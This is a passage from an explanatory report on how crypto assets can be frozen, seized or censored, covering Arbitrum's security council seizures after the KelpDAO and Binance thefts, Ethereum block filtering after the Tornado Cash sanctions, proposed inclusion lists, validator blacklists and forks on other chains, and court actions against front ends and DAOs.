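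The emergency route can be fast, but it isn't always. On 13 October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told the council about a bug at 12:23 pm New York time, and the upgrade was complete at 2:30 pm (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). In May 2026 the council took nearly three days to repair a flaw in one of the contracts that carry out votes (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). Elem and Talmon's median of about 30 minutes for key holders would be optimistic for a committee of this size.

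An ordinary Arbitrum upgrade takes about seven weeks. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the timetable: a week of discussion on the forum, a week for an informal vote, two weeks for the binding vote, and about 18 days before the change takes effect. These stages add up to 46 days. The official estimate is 49, probably because it includes a three-day wait before the binding vote. A proposal needs the backing of at least 1 million ARB to reach that vote. For changes to the network's core contracts, half of the delegated ARB has to take part, subject to a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. People who dislike a change can withdraw their money during the final delay, but they get no time to do so before an emergency upgrade.

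Control of the inbox contract is worth more than a private key because of how Arbitrum works out who owns what. Its balances are the result of applying the network's rule, the APPLY function from the first section, to every message in the inbox in turn:

S₀ → APPLY(S₀, m₁) = S₁ → APPLY(S₁, m₂) = S₂ → …

If message m is an ordinary payment, the rule checks the owner's signature. But some messages come from Ethereum without an Arbitrum signature. Ethereum has already verified who sent them, so the rule uses the sender address supplied by the inbox contract. The contract normally shifts that address by a fixed amount, a step called aliasing, so that a message from Ethereum can't be mistaken for one from an account on Arbitrum. Anyone who can rewrite the contract can remove that step and name any account as the sender, and every computer on Arbitrum will then move that account's money while following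 the rule correctly.

### April 2026: ether stolen from KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its holders have put up as security for other services. The bridge that carries rsETH between blockchains relied on a single verifier, and on 18 April 2026 attackers got that verifier to approve a false message. This gave them 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million on paper. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that they then pledged these tokens at lending services such as Aave and borrowed about $236 million in ether. They sent part of the proceeds to an ordinary account on Arbitrum One, and only they had its key.

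The council intervened about two days later, on 20 April, and froze 30,765.67 ether, the amount given in Arbitrum's own April report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The report puts the action at 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April, which must be a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the correct date. The error may have arisen because it was already 21 April in Europe.

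People who work on Arbitrum prepared the transaction, and the council's members checked and signed it. It did the following, in this order:

1. It upgraded the inbox contract on Ethereum, adding a function called sendUnsignedTransactionOverride that let the caller choose the sender.
2. It used the function to send Arbitrum a message with the attackers' address as the sender, transferring the ether to an address that ends in 0DA0.
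3. It restored the inbox contract's original code.

All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so every step had to succeed or none would take effect, and nobody else could use the new function between steps. Arbitrum kept running throughout, and other balances didn't change.

Arbitrum calls the action a freeze, but by this report's definition it was a seizure, because the ether left the attackers' address without their consent. The new address is almost all zeros, and probably nobody has a private key for it. Moving the ether again therefore requires another change to the inbox contract.

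Two days is slow for an emergency power, and the attackers could have left Arbitrum through a bridge in minutes. They apparently thought ether was safe in an account only they could sign for. One council member described "countless hours of debates" before the vote, and Arbitrum said law enforcement had supplied information about the attackers' identity. Some of the delay was therefore due to at least nine people having to decide whether to act at all.

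### October 2026: transfers that the key holder never signed

The council used the same method at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, after the Binance theft. It moved 8,425.997 ether and about 74.56 million ARB, together worth roughly $31 million at prices a few days later. Some reports give 29 October, which is the date in American time.

Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which draws on an analysis posted to the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians, gives the fullest account of the transfers. They appeared on Arbitrum as coming from the thief's address, with the signature fields blank. They used Arbitrum's transaction type 0x65, which normally carries unsigned messages from Ethereum. The ARB moved the same way as the ether. Although ARB is an issued token, nobody had to use a blacklist, because the token contract received what looked like an instruction from the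 holder.

The method defeated both of the thief's possible defences. The council's transfers used up the account's next serial numbers, which invalidated any payments the thief had signed in advance with those numbers. The transfers also bypassed a contract that the thief's address had put in control of its behaviour, because the instruction seemed to come from the account itself. The address had handed over control through EIP-7702, a recent Ethereum feature that an entity could also use to put spending limits on its own account.

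The upgrade is also easy to miss. The inbox contract had the same code before and after the Ethereum transaction, so a program that checks the code periodically would find no difference. Only the event log shows that the code changed and changed back. An entity has to watch that log on Ethereum, as well as its balance on Arbitrum, to know whether anyone has used this power.

Operators of other networks that use Arbitrum's software can do the same thing. On Arbitrum One, the security council shares this power with ARB holders, whose votes take longer. On a network that a company has built with the software, the power belongs to the network's owner, which may be the company alone.

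### Getting the money out again

Each seizure of ether took one transaction, but releasing it has involved votes, courts and lawyers. In April, Aave's developers, KelpDAO and three others proposed sending the KelpDAO ether to a fund for victims, and an informal vote approved the plan. On 1 May, eleven days after the seizure, a law firm served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO". The firm's clients had won court judgments against North Korea, one in 2015, and had never collected on them. According to The Defiant, the firm used the public attribution of the theft to North Korea to argue that the ether was North Korean property, which the country's creditors could claim.

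The DAO has no office, which makes it hard to serve with papers, so a federal court in New York authorised service on it directly. Gerstein, the creditors' lawyer, posted the notice under the proposal on Arbitrum's forum. Anyone who voted to release the ether then risked breaching a court order. Aave's American company asked the court to cancel the notice. On 8 May the judge allowed a vote to transfer the ether to that company and ruled that voters wouldn't be in breach, but the restraint would still apply to the ether at its new address. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told voters that the company still couldn't spend or lend the money and that the court had yet to decide who should have it.

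Binance was more cautious with the October assets. In its proposal of 5 November, it promises to cover the Arbitrum Foundation, the network's developer Offchain Labs, and the individual council members against legal claims, with no upper limit. The proposal also includes a pause if a court forbids the transfer. Binance's barrister told an Abu Dhabi court on 1 December that the company had reached an agreement in principle with the Foundation, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). By 2 December the binding vote had 160.6 million ARB in favour, just above the minimum of 150 million. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) lists a closing date of 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so the assets couldn't move before about 22 December.

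Ether fell from about $2,250 in early November to about $1,580 in early December, so the ether in the frozen address lost some $5.7 million in value while the procedure ran. An innocent holder whose treasury the council had taken by mistake would have suffered the same loss, with no chance to sell.

### Whether the council should have acted

*Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) describes the dispute that followed the April seizure. Defenders stressed that the ether was on its way to North Korea, a sanctioned state with nuclear weapons, and that the council touched nobody else's money. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly said, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact." Others pointed out that the council had the power to seize funds whether or not it acted, so letting the thieves keep the ether would have made Arbitrum look more neutral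 without changing how neutral it was.

That last argument is hard to answer. The power existed before the April seizure, and anyone who had studied Arbitrum's contracts could have found it. But Travers Smith suspects that many users didn't know about it, because people tend to think of a layer-2 network as infrastructure, closer to Ethereum than to a stablecoin. The council did act narrowly, but users can infer little from that about what it could do. One reply on Arbitrum's forum noted that the function that let the council impersonate the thief would also let it impersonate anyone else.

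The rule that only a vote can release the ether, which also reassured defenders, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Nine signers moved the ether to the 0DA0 address by rewriting the inbox contract, and nine signers could move it out the same way without a vote. The constitution, their reputations and the prospect of a lawsuit discourage them from doing so.

The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro argued that decentralised finance is supposed to do without middlemen who can censor, and that a network which reverses thefts has brought them back. Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, said that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". The critics also worry that a government could compel the council to act against a dissident as easily as against a thief.

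The restraining notice gave this worry some support by showing that a court can reach the DAO through its forum and that voters will take the order seriously. But the notice applied only to ether that the council had already taken. Nobody has reported a court ordering the council to seize money from a new address, though such an order is plausible. According to Travers Smith, the English High Court in 2023 ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending application, to use a flaw in its own software to recover assets from the $320 million Wormhole theft. Arbitrum's council could seize money without a flaw, but it would need nine signatures, and members in several countries might not all obey the same court.

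The lawyers worry about an honest mistake more than either camp seems to. If investigators traced stolen money to the wrong address, that address's owner might have a claim against whoever received the assets and perhaps against the people who governed the network. Both targets in 2026 were thieves in highly public cases. The decision could be much harder for an address that a tracing company has merely linked to a suspect, as Conduit's dispute with Tether suggests.

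Several people on the forum supported the April action but asked the council to publish rules for the next one. They wanted to know who may request a seizure, what evidence it takes, and whether the authorities had asked for this one. Capozzalo and Russo also want published rules, and propose that the council act only on objective triggers, such as a link to a sanctioned group under published tracing standards. ARB holders would then have to approve the seizure within a fixed time, or the assets would go back automatically.

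Published triggers would help an honest entity judge its risk before moving its treasury to Arbitrum, although linking an address to a sanctioned group still depends on a tracing company's judgement. Automatic return is a harder case because it would protect an innocent owner from waiting indefinitely, but would also return stolen money to the thief if turnout were too low. In the vote on the Binance assets, support passed the minimum only two days before the deadline, by less than 11 million ARB.

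Capozzalo and Russo also think that networks with and without councils should coexist so that users can choose. They describe Stage 2 networks as having no council that can intervene. L2BEAT's definition is slightly looser. It allows a Stage 2 network to keep a council for bugs that can be proved on the blockchain, but the network must give users at least 30 days to leave before any other change. An entity on such a network would still need to see the announcement and withdraw its money in time.

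## Base chains: validators that censor, halt or rewrite

An entity that withdraws its ether from a layer-2 network to Ethereum no longer depends on the layer-2's sequencer and security council, but it still needs somebody to put its transactions into blocks. Many of Ethereum's operators have refused to do this for sanctioned addresses, but that has only delayed payments. Validators on several smaller chains have gone much further and stopped the network or frozen a thief's coins.

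### How a transaction gets into an Ethereum block

Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator at random to propose the block, and a committee of other validators votes on it. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) puts the committee at about 30,000 validators. The proposer could fill the block itself, but over 90% of validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets them sell the job to specialists. The specialists pay for it because they can earn extra money, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), by choosing and ordering the transactions.

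Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, describe how a transaction gets into a block. Suppose the DAO pays its hosting company in ether. The payment first waits in the public pool, where companies called builders look for transactions. A builder combines some of them with orders that customers sent it privately, assembles a full block and offers the proposer a price for using it. A relay, a go-between that both sides trust, checks the block and passes on the best offer. The proposer can see the price but not the contents until it signs. The relay then releases the full block for the committee to vote on.

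A builder can leave the DAO's payment out of a block. A relay can reject every block that contains the payment, so builders who want to use that relay have to leave it out too. The proposer can't inspect the block, but it can choose to connect only to relays that filter. Committee members can refuse to vote for a block because of what is in it, though they risk a penalty. Boss and Bodó rate the influence of builders and relays as high, the proposer's as medium and the committee's as medium to low.

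### How many blocks excluded sanctioned addresses

After the United States sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash in August 2022, several relays began filtering out transactions that involved addresses on the OFAC list. Haig reported in October, in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*, that most blocks seemed to exclude such transactions. The share peaked at 79%, according to Blockworks. The Block reported in *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* that it later fell because validators had switched to relays that don't filter.

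These figures show which relays delivered the blocks, so they are only a rough guide to what the blocks left out. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to filter had let some sanctioned transactions through, especially on days when OFAC updated its list. Builders can also filter while using a neutral relay. In late August 2023, after a US court upheld the sanctions, builders responsible for about 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by New York Fed economists, found that from then until the end of that year, a single builder, Titan, built nearly all the blocks with such transactions that the two largest proposers accepted.

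In the latest count, a 24-hour snapshot taken by the tracking site MEV Watch in August 2026, relays that the site classes as filtering made 38.7% of deliveries. Their share of blocks was higher because several relays can deliver the same block, and the 15,287 deliveries covered only 6,485 blocks. One filtering relay, bloXroute Regulated, delivered 3,641 of those blocks, or 56%. Together, the filtering relays delivered between 56% and 91% of the blocks, depending on how often they delivered the same ones.

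Even so, the filters probably stop very little now. A block can pass a filter simply because no sanctioned payment was waiting, and an American court overturned the Tornado Cash sanctions in November 2024. The developers behind the main proposal to force inclusion concede that builders and relays now censor very few transactions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein report an average of 8.3 censored transactions per block in September 2025, but they count any transaction that offered a high enough tip and was still left out, perhaps because the builder preferred a private order.

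Transactions with sanctioned addresses didn't immediately fall either. Boss and Bodó found an average of about 12 transactions with a sanctioned address in the five days before its listing and 26 in the five days after. They suggest that owners may have moved money out before the filters took effect.

### Why partial exclusion only delays a payment

Suppose that a share c of blocks, assigned at random, excludes the DAO's payment. The chance that it first gets in at the nth block is cⁿ⁻¹(1−c), so on average it takes 1/(1−c) blocks:

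expected wait = 12/(1−c) seconds

| Share of blocks that exclude the payment | Expected wait | Chance of waiting more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | practically none |
| 80% | 1 minute | 0.001% |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 95% |
| 100% | forever | 100% |

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the 80% figure on a developers' call ten days after the sanctions, Blockworks reported in *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*.

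Builders and relays would struggle to push c much above 90% by themselves. In the August 2026 snapshot, builders supplied blocks for 6,485 of the day's 7,200 slots. Proposers presumably filled most of the others themselves from the public pool. If every builder and relay refused the DAO's payment but these proposers didn't filter, one of them would include it after about two minutes on average.

The formula assumes that censoring blocks arrive at random. Ethereum chooses proposers at random, but the same builder can win many auctions in a row. Two builders made over 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025, and Titan alone made 54% in the August snapshot. If a dominant builder refused the payment during a busy hour, the wait could be longer than the table shows. Blockworks' rule of thumb that Ethereum is free of censorship below about 99% exclusion is too optimistic for a borrower who has to add collateral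 within minutes.

Someone with no official power could also pay validators to delay a transaction. In Spiesberger and Hartenstein's model, where everyone takes the most profitable offer, a briber only has to beat the transaction's tip and cover the cost of paying the bribe. For a median transaction in late 2025, this cost about €0.10 per slot, or €720 for a full day. But the target can defend itself cheaply by raising its tip, which it pays only once, while the briber has to beat the new tip in every slot.

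A payment can be blocked permanently only if c = 1 or if validators also reject other proposers' blocks that contain it. The committees' votes decide which of two competing chains counts. If validators with most of the voting power ignored every block containing the DAO's payment and built on the previous block instead, those blocks would drop out of the chain, and the payment with them. The DAO's key would still work, but its ether would be frozen until the majority relented. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the software company Gnosis, warned of this in October 2022, when the share of filtered blocks passed one half. Nobody has reported Ethereum validators doing this to enforce sanctions.

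### Rules that would force inclusion

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will write the split between proposers and builders into the protocol, as Chowdhary explains in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026). This should reduce the need for relays, but builders will still choose the transactions. Developers have moved the upgrade's activation on the last test network from October to 15 December 2026 and haven't set a date for Ethereum itself, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

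*EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, describes the change that would force inclusion, called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL). In each slot, a small group of validators would each publish a list of transactions from the public pool that ought to go in. The next block would have to include them, or the voting committee would reject it. The group would have 16 members, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec*, and a transaction would need to be on only one member's list. If 90% of validators left the DAO's payment off their lists, the chance that all 16 members did so would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The expected wait would fall from two minutes to roughly 15 seconds.

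Developers removed FOCIL from the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep that upgrade manageable (Ethereum Foundation, *checkpoint 8*, 2026). FOCIL is now the main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá, which is expected in the second quarter of 2027 but has no confirmed date, according to ethereum.org's page *Hegotá*. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, which supports FOCIL, acknowledges that a censoring proposer could get around it by skipping its slot or filling the block with junk, though both cost money.

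Spiesberger and Hartenstein raise a stronger objection, that members of the group would face no penalty for leaving a transaction off their lists, so someone could bribe all of them for less than €2 per block. They propose that each builder publish the transactions it leaves out, and that the next builder lose its whole reward unless it includes them. They estimate that this would make a long delay about ten times as expensive. Neither design would help against a majority of voters determined to keep a transaction out, because both rely on the voters to reject blocks that break the rule.

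### Halts and blacklists on other chains

On 6 October 2022, an attacker forged withdrawal proofs at a bridge to BNB Chain, the network that Binance started, and created 2 million BNB worth about $570 million. The chain's core team and validators paused the network. They then released software with the attacker's address on a built-in blacklist, according to *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a study by the security lab of the crypto exchange Bybit. Only $100–110 million left the chain, so the intervention kept about four fifths of the stolen value there. BNB is a native asset with no issuer, but the validators could still freeze the attacker's coins by agreeing to reject transactions from that address.

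BNB Chain also has a less visible filter, the builders who assemble its blocks. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders may offer blocks to the chain's validators, so builders choose the transactions before a validator sees them.

Sui's validators froze coins without stopping the network. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The validators froze $162 million of it by adding the thief's addresses to a configuration file on their machines and restarting the machines. This worked because a transaction on Sui needs signatures from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the coins they pledge to take part, so validators with slightly more than a third can block it. On Ethereum, a censor needs the cooperation of nearly all validators, or of a majority willing to reject other validators' blocks.

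The validators then voted by stake on whether to take the money back, and 90.9% approved. The vote turned the freeze into a seizure by allowing a transfer from the thief's addresses to a multisig that would hold the coins for Cetus's customers. Sui's software had contained the blocking function since April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the validators used it. Aptos, which uses the same programming language, added a similar function six weeks after the theft.

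### The scan of 166 chains

The Cetus freeze prompted Bybit's lab to look for similar functions on other chains. *Blockchain Freezing Exposed*, which Bybit released on 12 November 2025, reports that 16 chains can freeze funds and 19 more could with small changes. These figures have circulated widely, and Elem and Talmon cite them.

The researchers developed a prompt using Sui's code, had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, search the code of 166 networks that the exchange supports, and checked the results by hand. Five of the 16 chains, including BNB Chain and VeChain, keep their blacklists in published code. VeChain blocked 469 addresses after a $6.6 million theft in 2019. Ten others, including Sui, keep their blacklists in files that outsiders can't see. HECO, a chain linked to the exchange Huobi, uses a contract whose administrators can block an address immediately.

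The figure of 19 is less significant than it seems. Many of these chains use the Cosmos toolkit, which has a list of internal accounts that can't receive ordinary payments. Adding a thief's address to that list would take new code, which validators would have to install as an upgrade. Almost any chain could freeze an address if its validators did that. One network, Dymension, is also counted twice.

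The scan also missed things. Bybit admits it nearly cleared the Plume network because the relevant code was in a separate repository. Berachain, Sonic and Flow were among the 166 but in neither group, yet Elem and Talmon record a halt on Berachain and an account freeze on Sonic in November 2025, and a recovery on Flow in December that covered 1,060 addresses. Arbitrum was among the 19, and five months after the report its security council took the ether stolen from KelpDAO. An entity choosing a chain can't rely on a list of existing functions, because validators who can agree on an upgrade within days can add new functions.

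### Forks that give the money back

When an attacker drained TheDAO in 2016, Ethereum had no blacklist, and its developers eventually changed the balances directly. In July they released software that moved the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. The software left earlier blocks intact but made one change to the ledger that no valid transaction could have made. The developers had time to arrange this because TheDAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

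Nobody could force operators to install the new software. Some kept the old version, and their chain survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins. A fork therefore takes an asset away only on the chain that the fork's supporters use. Most users and exchanges moved to the new chain, so the attacker was left with the less valuable coins.

Gnosis Chain, which grew out of Köppelmann's company, changed its rules through a fork in December 2025 to recover stolen money. The previous month, an attacker had exploited Balancer, an exchange that runs on several chains. The board that governs Gnosis Chain's bridge halted withdrawals of the main tokens to keep stolen assets from leaving. About 30 days later, the validators adopted the fork, which recovered $9.4 million. Köppelmann had called the filtering of Ethereum's blocks a "sad milestone in censorship". The fork was a far stronger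 intervention, although it targeted stolen money and was backed by a vote.

Elem and Talmon find a success rate of 87.8% for interventions by vote and 38.0% for those by a fixed set of key holders. The sample included only five votes, and most dealt with money that somebody had already stopped.

### Why Bitcoin and Ethereum are harder to stop

A blacklist or a fork works only if enough operators run the software that contains it. On BNB Chain, one core team wrote the update and a few dozen validators installed it. Ethereum has eleven versions of its software from different teams, and its validators are spread over many countries. Bitcoin has no foundation or company that could order an upgrade, and anyone with the right hardware can become a miner. Its blocks arrive about every ten minutes, so partial censorship causes longer delays than on the other two chains. If miners with 90% of the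 computing power excluded a payment, it would take an average of 100 minutes to get into a block.

The number of validators can still give a false sense of safety, because one company may run thousands of them. Large validators could profit by shutting others out. One with 10% of the voting power normally earns 10% of the rewards, but it would earn a sixth of them in a coalition that held 60% and ignored everybody else's blocks. Earlier research concluded that every validator would want to join such a coalition. Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, find that this may not hold for the largest ones. Any of them left out of the coalition would earn nothing, so in some cases the largest validators would earn less as a group than if they accepted everyone's blocks. Without them, the small validators would struggle to gather enough votes. The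 model covers only income, but a court order or a threat of prosecution could also change what validators decide.

Income doesn't explain how Ethereum's largest validators responded to the Tornado Cash sanctions either. Liberty Street Economics studied the ten largest proposers up to the end of 2023. The top two, which proposed about 40% of all blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions even though the fees were 15–23% lower. The economists infer that Ethereum resists censorship partly because large operators value that resistance for its own sake. Two companies can change their minds, or receive an order, much more easily than thousands of independent validators can. Finalising blocks takes two thirds of the votes, so the two could have stopped it with their 40%, but they would have needed allies to keep a payment out for good.

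## Websites, domains and hosted nodes

A payment must reach the validators to get into a block. Most people use a contract through a website and a hosted node. The companies that run these services can refuse to serve a user, but they don't control the money.

### From a domain name to a contract

Suppose a member of the DAO from the earlier example wants to vote on the payment to the hosting company. They type the DAO's domain name into a browser, and the domain name system, the internet's directory, converts it into the numeric address of a web host. The company that sold the name, called the registrar, keeps the record that links it to a host. The host then sends the browser the code for the front end, which is the website or app people use to interact with a smart contract.

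When the member clicks to approve the payment, the front end prepares a transaction for the member's wallet to sign. The wallet gets the account's balance, its next serial number and the current fee from a hosted node, then sends the signed transaction through the same node. The contract receives the sender's address and the instruction, but no information about the website or node they came through, so it works the same for someone who uses neither.

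| Service that disappears | What the member loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | The usual way to find the site | The same site under another name |
| Web host | The page itself | A copy on another host or on the member's own computer |
| Wallet app | The program that signs | The key, which another wallet can import |
| Hosted node | Current balances and a route to the network | Another provider, or the member's own node |

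Some projects try to avoid relying on a registrar or a web host. They publish the front end on IPFS, a network of computers that store copies of one another's files, and register a name with the Ethereum Name Service, which keeps its records in smart contracts. No registrar can take the name away, but most browsers can't open it directly. Visitors usually go through a gateway, a server that fetches the page for them, and the gateway's operator can block the page.

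### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding who paid whom on Ethereum, lost nearly all of these services within days in August 2022. Its main contracts are pools that each accept one fixed amount, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. A depositor receives a secret code, and whoever has the code can later withdraw the same amount to a new address. Deposits and withdrawals are public, but observers can't match them if enough people use the pool. If a thousand people have each deposited 1 ether, a given withdrawal could belong to any of them.

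In 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the pools. A DAO still votes on some optional features, but it can't change the pools either. An attacker seized control of the DAO in May 2023 and took some of its tokens, but the pools kept working under the same rules.

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The three thefts it listed total only about $559 million. The tracing company Elliptic estimated the criminal proceeds at roughly $1.5 billion, so the Treasury's figure probably covers all the money that had passed through the service, including money from people who wanted privacy.

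The Tornado Cash website went offline. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where the developers kept their code, removed the project and suspended their accounts. The node providers Infura and Alchemy stopped relaying requests to the contracts. Circle, which issues USDC, blacklisted the contracts' addresses and froze about $75,000 of USDC in them. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so anyone with the secret code for an ether deposit could still withdraw it.

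Withdrawing did become harder. A token transfer is simple enough to write by hand, but a Tornado Cash withdrawal needs a mathematical proof that the user has a valid code, and only software can compute that proof. Users had to find a copy of the front end or run the program themselves. GitHub restored the source code in September, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still read and publish it.

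The copies created a new risk of theft. In early 2024 users discovered that someone had hidden malicious code in a version of the front end on IPFS. It sent depositors' secret codes to a private server. The pools pay whoever presents a valid code, so anyone who received one could withdraw the money without breaking into the pools.

Other websites also turned away people with only a trivial connection to Tornado Cash. Shortly after the sanctions, someone sent 0.1 ether from Tornado Cash to the addresses of several celebrities and crypto executives, who couldn't refuse the payment. The website of the lending service Aave screened visitors with a tracing company's software and blocked some of the recipients. Aave's contracts had no such filter, so recipients who knew how to use them without the website could still repay a loan.

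### How much use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares weekly averages for the ether pools before and after the sanctions, using every deposit and withdrawal from January 2020 to December 2023. The table's figures for new addresses come from the study's regression estimates.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
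|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Most of the lost value came from the 100-ether pool, where weekly deposits fell by about 16,300 ether. The fall also weakened the service, because a mixer with fewer users hides each of them less well.

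The amount of ether in the pools fell much less. Average balances rose by about 154 ether in the smallest pool, 575 in the 1-ether pool and 1,627 in the 10-ether pool, but fell by 4,314 in the largest, for a net loss of about 2,000 ether. The economists conclude from these balances that Tornado Cash stayed viable. But the average before the sanctions includes the service's early months, when its pools were still filling up, so a pool could exceed that average without regaining its mid-2022 size. The study's charts show that only the two smallest pools regained it.

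It is also hard to tell how much of the 74% fall in deposits came from losing the website. Brownworth and colleagues mention the missing website and the exchanges that blocked Tornado Cash addresses. The legal ban must also have deterred many Americans, and crypto prices had been falling for months. The study compares pools of different sizes, but the sanctions hit all of them at once, so no pool shows what would have happened without sanctions. The 74% figure is at best an upper estimate of how much a website takedown reduces deposits to a service that people can still reach by other means.

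The study found that the further participants were from the user, the less they cooperated with the sanctions. Users reacted most, block builders less, and validators hardly at all.

### The court ruling and the developers

The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash listed its website and 37 contracts, at least 20 of them unchangeable. Six users challenged the sanctions, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the law lets the government block the property of foreigners, but that the unchangeable contracts aren't anyone's property because nobody can stop other people from using them.

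The ruling is unlikely to help a typical DAO. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, says that many DAOs keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning wouldn't seem to apply to them. An admin key lets an entity repair bugs, but it also gives the authorities something to sanction. The argument about ownerless code doesn't protect a domain name or a rented server either, because each has an owner.

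The sanctions stayed in place for almost four more months, until the Treasury removed Tornado Cash and its addresses from the list on 21 March 2025. The department attributed its decision to a review of the legal and policy issues and said it was still worried about North Korean laundering (Lang, 2025, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court found that he had developed and maintained a tool that laundered more than $2 billion, according to its own summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the court hadn't set a date for the appeal, and supporters hoped for a hearing in 2027, according to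 *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, a report on the case by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund.

His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a developer who can't change the code should be responsible forever for what other people do with it. The argument is strong for deposits people made after his arrest, but weaker for the years before, when the developers kept improving the software around the pools and could have changed the website to screen deposits.

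In the United States, prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. None of these prosecutions can shut down the pools, because the defendants gave up that power in 2020. But the prosecutions may well discourage other developers from building or maintaining front ends for similar services.

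### Ooki DAO

The founders of the Ooki trading platform first ran it through a company, bZeroX, and then handed it to Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering leveraged trading without registering or checking its customers' identities. The DAO didn't defend itself, and the CFTC won a default judgment in June 2023.

The court had to decide whether a DAO with no owner or registered company could be a defendant. Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations* explains that the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose. That made it a "person" under derivatives law. The CFTC (2023) said it had also found the founders liable, in a separate order, as members of the DAO for debts arising from its violations.

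The judgment, the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), fined the DAO $643,542 and told it to take down the pages that offered illegal trades. It also bound companies that weren't part of the case. Any web host or domain registrar in the United States that learned of the order had to do the following:

- remove the pages within its control
- preserve its documents about the website
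- tell the CFTC's lawyers about any other Ooki website

Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, another law firm's summary, says the court considered the website critical to shutting down the platform. Tornado Cash suggests that this is only partly right, because a takedown can cut off most of the public, but a contract keeps accepting transactions from anyone who knows how to send them. The order doesn't mention validators or hosted nodes, and a web host with no American business could ignore it. Nobody appeared for the DAO to challenge the court's reasoning.

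### Hijacked websites

A thief who takes over a domain name can do more harm than a court that removes it. On 9 August 2022, attackers changed the domain records of Curve, a large exchange that runs as smart contracts. Visitors who typed the correct name arrived at a copy of the site. The copy prompted them to approve a malicious contract, which took tokens from their wallets.

The attackers stole about $570,000, of which Binance later recovered $450,000. Curve's contracts worked normally throughout, and people who used them without the website were safe. In May 2025 Curve lost control of the domain again and moved to a new one.

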